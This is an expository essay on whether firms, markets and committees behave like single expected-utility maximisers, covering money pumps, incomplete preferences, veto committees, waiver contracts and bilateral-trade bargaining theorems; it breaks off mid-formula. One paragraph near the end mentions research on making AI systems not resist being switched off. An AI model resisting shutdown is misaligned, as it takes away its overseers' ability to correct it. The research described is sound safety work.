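# Do firms, markets and committees take every certain gain? Groups as expected-utility maximisers

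## Avoiding sure losses and taking certain gains

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. It describes a decision maker who gives every possible outcome a number, averages the numbers for each option, weighted by probability, and picks the option with the highest average. Economists often apply the theory to groups as well as individuals. They may give a firm, a household or a whole national economy one utility function and treat its joint choices as those of one decision maker. A group treated this way is called an aggregate agent.

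The extension is sound only if groups behave like a consistent decision maker, which meets two standards. First, it never accepts a sure loss, meaning a set of trades that leaves it poorer whatever happens. Second, it never turns down a certain gain, meaning a set of available trades that together leave it with more of some resource and less of none, whatever happens. A group can meet the first standard and still fail the second.

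### Utility functions and gaps in preference

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, uses a person who values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. A stranger offers to take one apple from this person and flip a fair coin, paying one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the offer is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple is worth 1, so the person should trade. In general, for a gamble X that yields each outcome o with probability p(o),

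EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

and an expected-utility maximiser likes X at least as much as Y exactly when EU(X) is at least as large as EU(Y).

The scale of a person's utilities is arbitrary. Doubling all of them, or adding a million to each, changes none of that person's choices. But this means nobody can work out what a group wants by adding up its members' utilities, because each member's utilities could be multiplied by any positive number.

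In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson lists four conditions on preferences that together guarantee an expected-utility function, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Transitivity means that someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same odds, does not reverse their ranking. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no shift in probabilities could offset them.

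Completeness matters most for groups. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the decision maker either prefers one or counts them as equally good. A diner who ranks pepperoni pizza above mushroom, and mushroom level with anchovy, has complete preferences. In *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019) describes a diner with incomplete preferences. This diner prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese but will never swap either for the other, and so keeps whichever of the two is already on the table.

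Such a gap is easy to confuse with indifference, but a slight improvement to one option can distinguish them. A diner who finds two pizzas exactly equal will switch from one to the other for a penny, while a diner with a gap may refuse. The economist Michael Mandler explains why in *Economics without Preferences* (2025): improving one of two options that a person cannot compare need not make it better than the other.

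### A money pump in three steps

Preferences that run in a circle expose their owner to a money pump, a sequence of trades that are each acceptable when offered and that end in a sure loss. Gustafsson sets his example in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth a small cut in pay. Between A and C the difference in pay is large enough to win, so the candidate prefers C to A. The dean, who wants a $20 bribe each time, makes three offers:

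- contract C in exchange for A,
- contract B in exchange for C,
- contract A in exchange for B.

The candidate accepts all three and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. No utility function fits these preferences, since it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

A candidate who knows all three offers in advance can avoid the loss by taking C and stopping there, since accepting B would only lead to buying A back. Gustafsson concedes this and rearranges the offers so that the exploiter asks for payment at the start. In the dean's version, the candidate can first pay $20 to keep A and end the meeting. If the candidate declines, the dean will offer to swap A for B free of charge and, if the candidate declines that too, to swap A for C. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would choose C over A. The middle offer is therefore really a choice between B and C,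 and the candidate would choose B. That makes the opening offer a choice between A less $20 and B, and the candidate has already shown a willingness to pay $20 to get from B to A. So the candidate, knowing all the offers in advance, pays $20 to keep a contract they could have kept for free.

Sure losses can also build up from trades in quantities of goods. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a trader starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. The trader ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three fewer apples and the same number of oranges as at the start. The loss occurs because the trader gave four apples for each orange and later accepted only two or three.

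### The mushroom and pepper case

Accepting trades at inconsistent rates produces a sure loss, while refusing them forgoes a certain gain. The standard example of a forgone gain comes from Nate Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Suppose an agent refuses an offer of 1 pepper for 1 of its mushrooms. If someone then offers it 2 mushrooms for 1 of its peppers, it should accept. An agent that refuses both trades ends up with the same number of peppers as if it had taken both, but 1 fewer mushroom.

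Let m be the value of a mushroom to the agent and p the value of a pepper. Refusing to give a mushroom for a pepper implies m ≥ p. Refusing to give a pepper for 2 mushrooms implies p ≥ 2m. Together these give m ≥ 2m, which is impossible if a mushroom has positive value.

This reasoning treats m and p as fixed, which is reasonable when the trades are small compared with what the agent holds but can fail when they are large. A cook who has ten of each ingredient, uses them in pairs and has little use for spares may sensibly refuse either trade alone, since each would leave some of one ingredient unmatched, but would accept both as a package. So refusing the trades shows inconsistency only if they are small or the agent could consider them together.

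Yudkowsky makes a related argument about a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about the number of lives saved. The administrator can buy a liver transplant that saves 1 life for $1,000,000, a dialysis machine that saves 3 for $100,000, and hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected 100 for $10,000. An administrator who bought only the transplant could cancel it, buy the other two, save 103 lives instead of 1, and have $890,000 left. If no such rearrangement is possible, the administrator spends as if putting one consistent price on a life. Size matters here too, because a hospital with $100,000,000 cannot buy an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200,000,000, even though it is a bargain. Passing up that option does not show whether the hospital's spending is consistent.

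### Why avoiding sure losses does not yield a utility function

An agent that refuses every trade can never be money-pumped, so it meets the standard of avoiding sure losses. But it fails to take certain gains, because it turns down both the mushroom trade and the pepper trade.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell consider two diners who share one pizza. The diners jointly prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others. They trade only for something they jointly prefer, so no sequence of trades can bring them back to where they started with less money. Yet they have no utility function. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would equal both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then be equal, but the diners prefer pepperoni. Giving anchovy a utility between the other two would predict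 that they swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, but they refuse both swaps. If they hold mushroom and are offered those swaps in that order, they stay with mushroom when they could have had pepperoni.

Scholars disagree about whether such preferences are a defect. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. *Choices without preferences* (2025) goes further, treating the axiom as neither a compelling norm nor plausible psychology. Mandler argues that people who cannot rank their options can protect themselves from harm by sticking to the status quo. Gustafsson disagrees and constructs a money pump against incomplete preferences as well. His argument assumes that only the options still available should guide a choice. People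 who stick to the status quo in effect reject that premise, because they let what they held earlier decide.

Sticking to the status quo protects a group well against losses but is a poor way to make gains. In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a better rule: never follow a sequence of trades if another available sequence would end in something preferred. Diners who followed it would accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni, and their preferences would stay incomplete. Wentworth replies that the rule requires knowing in advance which trades will be offered. Diners who are offered anchovy may not know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later, however carefully they plan. Similarly, a real group that turned down two offers a year apart, with no reason to expect the second, could have recognised the missed gain only in hindsight.

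### Where the dispute began

The question about groups grew out of Wentworth's question about what utility function financial markets maximise. Traders can rarely extract free money from markets, and the usual arguments suggest that anything so hard to exploit must be maximising something. In 2019 he answered that markets avoid sure losses but have no utility function. The distribution of wealth among traders acts as a hidden state that makes a market's choices path-dependent, meaning that they depend on how the market reached its present position as well as on what it holds. He concluded that a committee of utility maximisers is often a better model than a single maximiser.

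Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, disagreed. In March 2023 he published a dialogue, a stylised account of a conversation from more than a year earlier. The conversation began as part of a public debate between Wentworth and Yudkowsky, and Wentworth and Soares continued it the next morning. Soares wrote both speakers' lines, but Wentworth told him that the dialogue never seriously misrepresented his views.

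In the dialogue, Wentworth argues that competition weeds out systems that others can drain of resources, but that no comparable pressure removes path dependence. He therefore expects groups to avoid sure losses and often to pass up certain gains. Soares replies that members who want more resources, and are competent enough to see a gain, will find some arrangement for taking it. He grants that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps, but considers this a much weaker claim than the one he disputes.

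Soares largely persuaded Wentworth, who wrote in a comment on the dialogue that the argument was correct at least for markets of fairly intelligent agents, but that he was unsure how far it extended to less capable ones. Most real groups fall somewhere between a bacterium and an ideal trader in capability, so whether the argument applies to them remains a factual question.

### Three readings of a missed gain

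"The group missed a certain gain" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others. Soares's dialogue includes cases that distinguish them.

**The group's total resources could have been larger.** Suppose a market consists of Alice and Bob, and an outsider offers two trades. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice objects to the first and Bob to the second, so the market takes neither. Together, the trades would have added 2 peppers to the total and left the number of mushrooms unchanged.

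**Every member could have held more.** The two trades alone leave Alice 2 peppers up and Bob where he began. If Alice then gives Bob one pepper, a transfer called a side payment, each of them is one pepper better off. Where the law, distrust or the nature of the good prevents side payments, a group can fall short of its largest possible total even though no available option would have left every member with more.

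**Every member expects to gain before the offer arrives.** Suppose Alice and Bob know that one of two offers is coming, with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. They cannot pay each other. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer arrives, each has an expected gain of $499,999.50. Once the offer arrives, one of them is certain to lose $1 by accepting it, so a group that lets any member veto the offer at that stage will refuse it.

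Two people can also both expect to gain when their combined wealth does not grow. If Alice thinks rain is 70 per cent likely and Bob thinks it is 30 per cent likely, each expects to gain 40 cents on average by betting the other a dollar on whether it will rain, although the bet only moves a dollar from one to the other.

A count of a farm's or a firm's output is evidence about total gains. An experiment that records what each bargainer takes home can show whether everyone could have had more, and a vote held before anyone knows who will win or lose is evidence about expected gains. How much a missed gain counts against a model of the group depends on what the group's supposed utility function covers. If it covers only total resources, any missed increase in the total counts against the model. But Soares points out that a group may consistently care about who holds what, so that a thousand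 peppers for Alice and a thousand for Bob are different outcomes. Such a group can turn down a larger total without being inconsistent. Turning down an arrangement that would have left every member with more is much harder to justify.

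## Groups that act only by unanimous consent

Giving every member a veto protects a group against money pumps. If the members have consistent preferences and block any trade that would leave them worse off, no series of accepted trades can return them all to where they started, minus a fee, because whoever paid the fee would be worse off. But the same vetoes can block trades that would together benefit everyone. Wentworth first took this to be a permanent feature of groups, and later argued that members would write contracts to remove it.

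### Representing preferences by a committee

Wentworth's original case for committees rests on a mathematical result. *Why Subagents?* shows how to represent any preferences without cycles, over a finite number of options, by a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Its pizza example has four options: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and both toppings. The committee prefers one topping to none and two to one, but has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom.

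To construct the members, put the options in a line so that each option comes after everything it beats. This is always possible if the preferences have no cycles, and an option's place in the line can serve as its utility. Because pepperoni and mushroom are unranked, there are two such lines:

- cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both
- cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both

Each committee member follows one line. Moving from pepperoni to both toppings is a step forward in each line, so both members approve it. Moving from pepperoni to mushroom is a step forward for one member and a step back for the other, who vetoes it. The committee approves exactly the moves that the original preferences favour and otherwise keeps what it has. The method works for any finite set of options, if necessary with one member for every possible line.

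The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of members that can reproduce it. It is 1 for a complete ranking and 2 for the pizza preferences. It need not rise with the number of unranked options. If a group has no preference among thirty options, two members with exactly opposite rankings are enough, because one of them will veto any swap. With infinitely many options, the order dimension can be infinite.

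These members are mathematical devices. One undecided diner can make the same choices as two stubborn diners who must agree, so an outsider who sees only the choices cannot tell how many people made them.

The method also covers path-dependent choices, once each option's description includes the relevant history. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The conflict disappears if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as separate options. In a market, the relevant history is the distribution of wealth. Prices can be the same under two different distributions, but traders will not voluntarily move from one to the other if that makes someone poorer.

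Wentworth's result does not cover uncertain outcomes, and in 2019 he called extending it to them a wide-open problem. Robert Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* had already given part of an answer. It removes completeness from a standard list of axioms for choice under uncertainty, and the remaining axioms lead to a set of expected-utility functions rather than a single one. Each function could represent a committee member, and it can value a prize differently in different states of the world, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Nau's theorem describes preferences at a single moment, so it does not establish how a path-dependent group would behave over time.

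Economists also use imaginary committees to describe individuals. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, a 2025 paper, models a person as several selves, each with a range of beliefs about what will happen. A self approves of choosing one option over another if at least one of its beliefs supports that choice, and the person considers the first option at least as good as the second only if every self approves.

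### Two trades that Alice and Bob veto

In Soares's example, Alice vetoes an offer that would take 1 pepper from her and give Bob 2 mushrooms, and Bob vetoes an offer that would take 2 mushrooms from him and give Alice 3 peppers. If they accepted both offers and Alice gave Bob 1 pepper, each would end up with 1 more pepper than they started with.

Alice and Bob miss this gain because they vote on the offers separately and do not compensate each other. Voting on the two offers as a package would solve the problem, since Alice would gain and Bob would lose nothing.

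Side payments would help even if the offers arrived separately. Suppose Alice and Bob both value a mushroom at q peppers, and the trades are small compared with what they own. The mushroom offer is then worth 2q − 1 peppers to the pair, and the pepper offer is worth 3 − 2q. These values add up to 2, so at least one offer is worth taking whatever q is. If a mushroom is worth 1 pepper, both offers are worth taking, and whoever gains can compensate whoever loses. If a mushroom is worth 3 peppers, only the mushroom offer is worth taking.

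Alice and Bob can do all this without forecasting future offers, because they can judge and settle each offer as it comes. *Why Subagents?* already allowed traders in a market to rearrange goods among themselves when an outside offer arrives. A market that does so would take at least one of these trades, while a committee that can only vote yes or no would take neither.

### The pizza contract

*Why Not Subagents?* considers a pair who cannot divide the gains so easily, because they share one pizza and trade nothing else. Wentworth and Lorell cast themselves as the diners and assign these utilities:

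| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David hold one pizza at a time and accept an offer to swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John blocks a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a move from anchovy to pepperoni, although both would welcome a move from mushroom to pepperoni. Under the contract, which they sign before any offers arrive, John gives up his veto on the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on the move from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, with sausage at the top, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

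To see the gain, suppose the pair is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then gets one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. Each row of the following table has probability 1/4.

| Start | Offer | Result with vetoes | Result with waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Anchovy | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |
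| Anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

With vetoes, the pair ends up with mushroom 1/4 of the time, pepperoni 1/4 and anchovy 1/2. David's expected utility is 2.25 and John's is 1.75. With waivers, they get pepperoni half the time and anchovy half the time, which gives David 2.5 and John 2. Waivers leave the chance of anchovy unchanged but move a probability of 1/4 from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them value 1 unit more, so each gains 0.25.

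The same contract fails if the pair starts with anchovy 3/4 of the time. David would then swap anchovy for pepperoni more often than mushroom for anchovy. His expected utility would fall from 2.625 to 2.5, so he would refuse to sign, even though John's would rise from 1.375 to 2.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John waives his veto for certain, and David waives his with probability w, decided by a random draw at the signing. John's waiver raises the chance of ending up with anchovy by 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and David's lowers it by w × 3/4 × 1/2 = 3w/8. These changes cancel when w = 1/3. The chance of mushroom then falls from 1/8 to zero, the chance of pepperoni rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and each diner gains 0.125.

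Keeping the chance of anchovy constant is only one way to share the benefit. David gains for any w below 2/3 and John for any w above 1/6, so they still have to bargain over which value between 1/6 and 2/3 to use. They may fail to agree if each can hide how much he dislikes a topping.

### From waivers to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" if the group prefers some option B to A but cannot rank a third option, C, against either of them. In the pizza case, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Waiving the veto on moves from A to C makes C more common, and waiving the veto on moves from C to B makes it less common. If waiving both leaves C more common than before, the members can lower the probability of the A-to-C waiver until C returns to its original share. If C has become less common, they can lower the probability of the C-to-B waiver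 instead. Either way, some probability moves from A to B, which everyone prefers.

Members will therefore want to keep changing their contract until no strong incompleteness remains. Any options still unranked at that point behave like ties. For example, suppose the group prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between mushroom and olive. It must rank pepperoni against olive, or its preferences would still be strongly incomplete. It cannot prefer olive to pepperoni, because it would then also prefer olive to mushroom. So it prefers pepperoni to olive, just as it would if mushroom and olive were equally good. The group can give tied options the same number and better options higher numbers, which produces a utility function over pizzas.

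But an expected-utility function requires independence and continuity as well as a ranking of pizzas. A commenter on the essay raised this problem, and the random contract illustrates it. John would refuse a contract under which he always waived his veto and David never did, because it would leave him 0.125 worse off. David would refuse one under which both always waived, because he would lose the same amount. Yet both accept a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the contract John refuses and a 1/3 chance of the one David refuses. An expected-utility maximiser who preferred neither contract to the status quo could not prefer a lottery between them, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of the two contracts' utilities and cannot exceed both. The pair therefore does not act like a single maximiser while negotiating, though it may after the draw.

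Randomising also leaves some gains untaken. Another commenter imagined that chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni arrive three times as often as chances to swap mushroom for anchovy, so that David waives with probability 1/3. If the pair holds mushroom and receives one chance to swap it for anchovy, then one to swap anchovy for pepperoni, it reaches pepperoni only a third of the time. Wentworth agreed that the contract was not the best possible, but his argument requires only that some improvement exists whenever preferences are strongly incomplete.

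### What the contract takes for granted

The deal works only if the diners roughly agree about which offers to expect. Each diner can estimate how many chances to swap mushroom for anchovy will arrive for every chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni. With the utilities above, a pair of waivers can benefit both diners, by their own estimates, only if John's number is less than four times David's. Otherwise, Wentworth and Lorell suggest, bets or insurance might make a deal possible.

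The essay also assumes that the diners think about future offers when they sign the contract but vote on each offer as if it were the last. This combination is odd, but Wentworth and Lorell note that it makes sense if a designer, or natural selection, fixes the members' preferences before trading starts. Ordinary diners would also look ahead when voting. If vegetarians are offering sausage pizza in exchange for mushroom, even someone who dislikes mushroom pizza has reason to hold one, though less reason as closing time approaches. A contract between such diners would need to set out a policy that adapts to new information, not just a fixed ranking of pizzas.

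Both kinds of swap must also be possible. If nobody will offer pepperoni to a pair that holds anchovy, John gains nothing in return for his waiver. One commenter pointed out that irreversible decisions can have this structure, because no trade can reverse a member's death. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument does not cover cases in which the members think some offer has no chance of being made.

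Finally, contracts take time and money to arrange. In the case where David waives with probability 1/3, the diners would not sign a contract if arranging it reduced each diner's utility by more than 0.125 units. Wentworth and Lorell argue that when the gains are larger, an outsider could design the contract and take a share of the benefit. They present this as a challenge to economists who deny that markets behave like a single maximiser, because if those economists are right, outsiders could make money by arranging such contracts.

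### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

In Soares's example of the lopsided offers, either Alice or Bob will gain $1,000,000 and the other will lose $1. They can accept such an offer without side payments or a second trade to balance the first if they agree to it before they know which of them it favours.

People can accept such an agreement even when their beliefs differ widely. If Alice cares only about her average winnings, she should sign as long as she thinks the offer that favours her has more than a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of coming up. Differences in belief can undo the pizza contract much more easily, because the loss from each waiver is about as large as the gain.

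Keeping the promise is the harder part. Once the offer arrives, the loser has nothing more to gain from the agreement and can save $1 by breaking it. A penalty of slightly more than $1 would prevent that. In general, the penalty has to exceed whatever the loser would save, so an agreement that might cost someone a house needs much stronger enforcement than one that might cost a dollar.

Soares thinks that sufficiently capable people would need neither a penalty nor a signed contract. He expects them to follow what he calls logical decision theory, on which a person asks which general way of deciding would turn out best and then sticks to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a similar idea for individuals, called resolute choice, in which a person picks the best plan at the outset and carries it out even if a different act later looks better. A fundamental problem, according to *Implementing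 Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), is whether people are psychologically capable of this. As a remedy, the paper proposes that a person rule out some later choices in advance, or give at least limited weight to earlier recommendations.

To keep to their plan, Alice and Bob need more than the resolve an individual would need. An individual who accepts a small loss to keep to their own plan can expect to enjoy its benefits. When Bob gives up his dollar, the million goes to Alice, so he has to honour an agreement that was good for him only before he knew the result.

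### Planning ahead with incomplete preferences

Thornley accepts that contracts can help members who do not look ahead, but denies that members who look ahead need complete preferences. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he proposed a rule he calls Caprice. Under this rule, one sequence of trades beats another if it is at least as good on all of the chooser's utility functions and better on at least one, and the chooser picks arbitrarily among the unbeaten sequences. For example, a chooser with David's and John's utility functions might hold mushroom and know it can swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni. It will not keep the mushroom, but it may end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, and it still has no preference between them.

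Wentworth's main objection was that choosers rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that they can use probabilities. Suppose there is an even chance that a pepperoni offer will follow anchovy, and that the chooser would accept it. Taking anchovy now is then a lottery with equal chances of pepperoni and anchovy, worth 2.5 on David's utilities and 2 on John's. Mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John, so Caprice rules out keeping it. If the pepperoni offer were less likely, the lottery would be worse than mushroom on John's utilities, and Caprice would allow either choice.

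A chooser that does not know a pepperoni offer might follow may well miss out on it. But Thornley points out that such a chooser has no reason to change its preferences, because it does not know what it has missed. The pressure to change would have to come from outside, such as from a designer who knew more.

He also argues that fixing a ranking in advance does not always help. Suppose a short-sighted chooser must take A or B. There is an even chance that taking B would make an improved A available; otherwise, taking A would make an improved B available. Whatever the chooser commits to, it has a one-half chance of ending up with the unimproved version of an option when it could have had the improved one. A commitment reduces that chance only if one possibility is more likely than the other. Wentworth's contract therefore also depends on forecasts, just as David and John needed to know how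 often they would start with anchovy to set the probability of David's waiver.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) supports planning ahead with a set of theorems. Petersen calls a chooser "opportunistic" if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proofs allow incomplete preferences, provided that no cycle of preferences includes a strict one. At each step, the chooser considers the plans it now finds acceptable and discards any that another of those plans beat at an earlier step. Petersen proves that a chooser that follows this rule is opportunistic when it knows which choices lie ahead. The result extends to uncertainty if the chooser also reasons backwards from the last decision. The chooser must still let options it has passed up affect what it does next, because backward reasoning alone is not enough. Gustafsson's money pump against incomplete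 preferences assumes that choosers ignore options they have passed up.

Wentworth doubted that such a chooser differs from a utility maximiser in any way that matters. In his comments on Petersen's essay, he argued that the chooser picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen had already addressed a similar worry in the essay, with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. An observer who sees the mule walking towards the hay can predict where it will end up, but that does not show that the mule prefers hay.

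Repeated choices can reveal the difference. A utility maximiser that considered hay and water equally good would always choose a slightly better bucket of water over the hay, whereas Petersen's mule might still choose either. To find out whether a committee has a single utility function, an observer would have to watch it make similar choices several times, with some of the options slightly improved, rather than rely on one consistent series of decisions.

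Petersen concedes that some gaps can close when unforeseen options appear, but proves a limit on how many. Suppose the options fall into separate classes and the chooser can compare them only within a class. It will then remain free to pick arbitrarily among the best options of the different classes, however many choices it faces. Wentworth and Petersen did not settle whether such gaps would persist in the actual behaviour of a capable chooser with many opportunities to trade.

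The debate continued because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that do not resist being switched off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025, revised July 2026), he proposes training systems to prefer one course of events to another only when both last equally long. He proves that, under further conditions, such a system maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. A chooser can therefore have gaps in its preferences and still behave much like an expected-utility maximiser.

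These results are about a single chooser, and Petersen notes that a group with several members is different. A single chooser with no preference between anchovy and pepperoni can plan to end up with pepperoni and has no reason to change course halfway. David and John lack a joint preference because they disagree. Once they hold anchovy, David will want to veto the pepperoni he agreed to. Caprice would also allow them to stop at anchovy, which John likes less than the mushroom they started with. So although planning ahead shows the pair which gain is available, John should agree to give up the mushroom only if he can rely on a commitment from David to allow the second swap.

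The members also need to agree on terms. In the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a later essay, Wentworth still expected members with vetoes to combine into an expected-utility maximiser of some sort. He added that the probabilities guiding its choices might reflect the members' bargaining power and match no one's beliefs. Another commenter questioned how anyone could assign bargaining power in such a group, since each member could threaten to veto everything until the others gave it an equal share.

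## How bargaining and majority voting lose gains that all members want

David and John could write their pizza contract because each knew how much the other liked every topping. Members of a real group often have to ask one another what they want, and they may lie if they would gain from it. This incentive to lie can by itself stop two expected-utility maximisers from making a trade that both want. Majority voting can lose such gains even when everyone's preferences are public, because a series of votes can lead a group to choose an option that every member likes less than one it has already rejected.

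### A sale between two people with private values

Suppose Bob owns a painting that is worth c thousand dollars to him and v thousand dollars to Alice. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Whenever v is greater than c, both would gain if Alice bought the painting at a price between the two values.

They might send their figures to a mediator, who arranges a sale at the midpoint whenever Alice's figure is higher. If Alice's true value is 0.8 and both report honestly, her expected gain is 0.16. If she reports 0.6 instead, she misses the sale whenever Bob's cost is between 0.6 and 0.8, but she pays 0.1 less in every sale that goes through. Her expected gain rises to 0.21. Bob has a similar reason to overstate his cost, and when both misreport in this way, some sales that would have benefited both do not happen.

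A cleverer pricing rule cannot solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure has all four of these properties:

- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and only then.
- Each trader, knowing their own value, expects to lose nothing by taking part.
- Each trader does best by reporting honestly if the other does.
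- No outsider puts in money.

The theorem applies when the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap. It also assumes both traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain.

The third property doesn't exclude anything that ordinary haggling can achieve, even though hagglers bluff, because some honest procedure can achieve it too. This result is known as the revelation principle. Suppose two hagglers have settled on their strategies. A mediator could ask for their true values and then carry out those strategies for them. Neither would have a reason to lie to the mediator unless they already had a reason to haggle differently.

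A short calculation shows why the four properties conflict for Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice's value for the painting were higher by a small amount d. She could still make the report she would have made at the lower value, pay the same on average, and gain an extra d each time she got the painting. She therefore has reason to report honestly only if her expected gain rises by at least d times her chance of getting the painting at the lower value. If every beneficial sale happens, that chance is v when her value is v, so her expected gain must be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values of v. Bob's expected gain must also average at least 1/6. But the sales create only 1/6 in total, so an outsider would have to contribute another 1/6.

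### Splitting the difference

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simpler procedure based on sealed offers. If Alice's offer is at least as high as Bob's asking price, the painting sells at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither person can improve on alone, they bid as follows:

- Alice offers 2v/3 + 1/12.
- Bob asks for 2c/3 + 1/4.

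Under this strategy, Bob's asking price is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12. If Alice raises her offer b slightly, she buys slightly more often, gaining v − b each time she makes one of these extra purchases. But she also pays half the increase whenever she would have bought anyway. The two effects cancel when v − b = ½(b − 1/4), which gives her formula.

Alice's offer reaches Bob's asking price only if her value v exceeds his cost c by at least 1/4. If her value is 0.6 and his cost is 0.4, she offers about 0.483 and he asks for about 0.517. They don't trade, though a sale at 0.5 would have left each of them 0.1 better off.

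To work out the average loss, let g be the gap between v and c. For gaps between 0 and 1, the probability density of g is 1 − g. The expected gains are therefore

all beneficial sales: ∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/6,

sales with a gap of at least 1/4: ∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

The two traders capture 27/32 (about 84 per cent) of the possible gains. They miss 7 of every 16 beneficial sales, but these are the ones with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case, as long as either trader can refuse to take part.

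The loss can be larger with other distributions of values. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that when the values are independent, the best procedure captures at least half of the possible gains, and for some distributions barely more than half. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) extends the one-half guarantee to markets in which buyers and sellers can pair off in different ways.

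The best procedure depends on what the traders believe about each other, so it may work badly if those beliefs are wrong. A more robust procedure would make honest reporting each trader's best choice whatever the other reports. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) proves that no such procedure can guarantee any fixed share of the gains, even if it makes random choices and destroys money. But destroying money can still help. For some distributions of the traders' values, a random procedure that charges the buyer more than it pays the seller, and destroys the difference, leaves each trader with many times the gain of any robust procedure that wastes nothing. Traders who agreed to it would do better on average, but they would sometimes have to destroy cash they could have kept.

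### Whether clever members find a side deal

Soares expected competent members to find a way to take any gain they could see. Alice and Bob reason perfectly, can pay each other and can sign any contract once they know their own values, but they still miss some beneficial sales. Competence and side payments are therefore not enough to secure every gain when values are private.

Alice and Bob can both see the missed gain once someone opens the sealed offers, so Soares's possible reply that neither of them saw it would hold only until then. Alice can work out from Bob's asking price of 0.517 that his cost is 0.4, and Bob can work out her value from her offer. They would then like to make the sale, but a second round would be part of the bargaining, and the theorem also covers this longer game. If they expected a second round, they would have less reason to make generous offers in the first,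 so to keep the 84 per cent they have to be willing to give up a gain that both can see.

An outsider who knew both values might still describe Alice and Bob as one maximiser, because they act like a single owner who has to pay 0.25 to move the painting from one house to the other. But there is no such moving cost, and the 0.25 would change if Alice and Bob changed their beliefs about each other.

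The same difficulty affects groups that try to maximise a weighted sum of their members' utilities. Someone has to find out what those utilities are, and each member may gain by exaggerating.

### When the lost sales can be recovered

If Alice and Bob know each other's values, they can trade at any price in between. They can also fix the price at 0.5 if both know only that Bob's cost is below 0.4 and Alice's value is above 0.6. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2 then produces every beneficial sale, because the only beneficial sale is between a seller with a cost of 1 and a buyer with a value of 3.

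Alice and Bob could also agree on terms before either has studied the painting. Suppose their contract gives the painting to whoever reports the higher value. Whether or not it changes hands, Alice pays Bob

1/4 + (v² − c²)/2,

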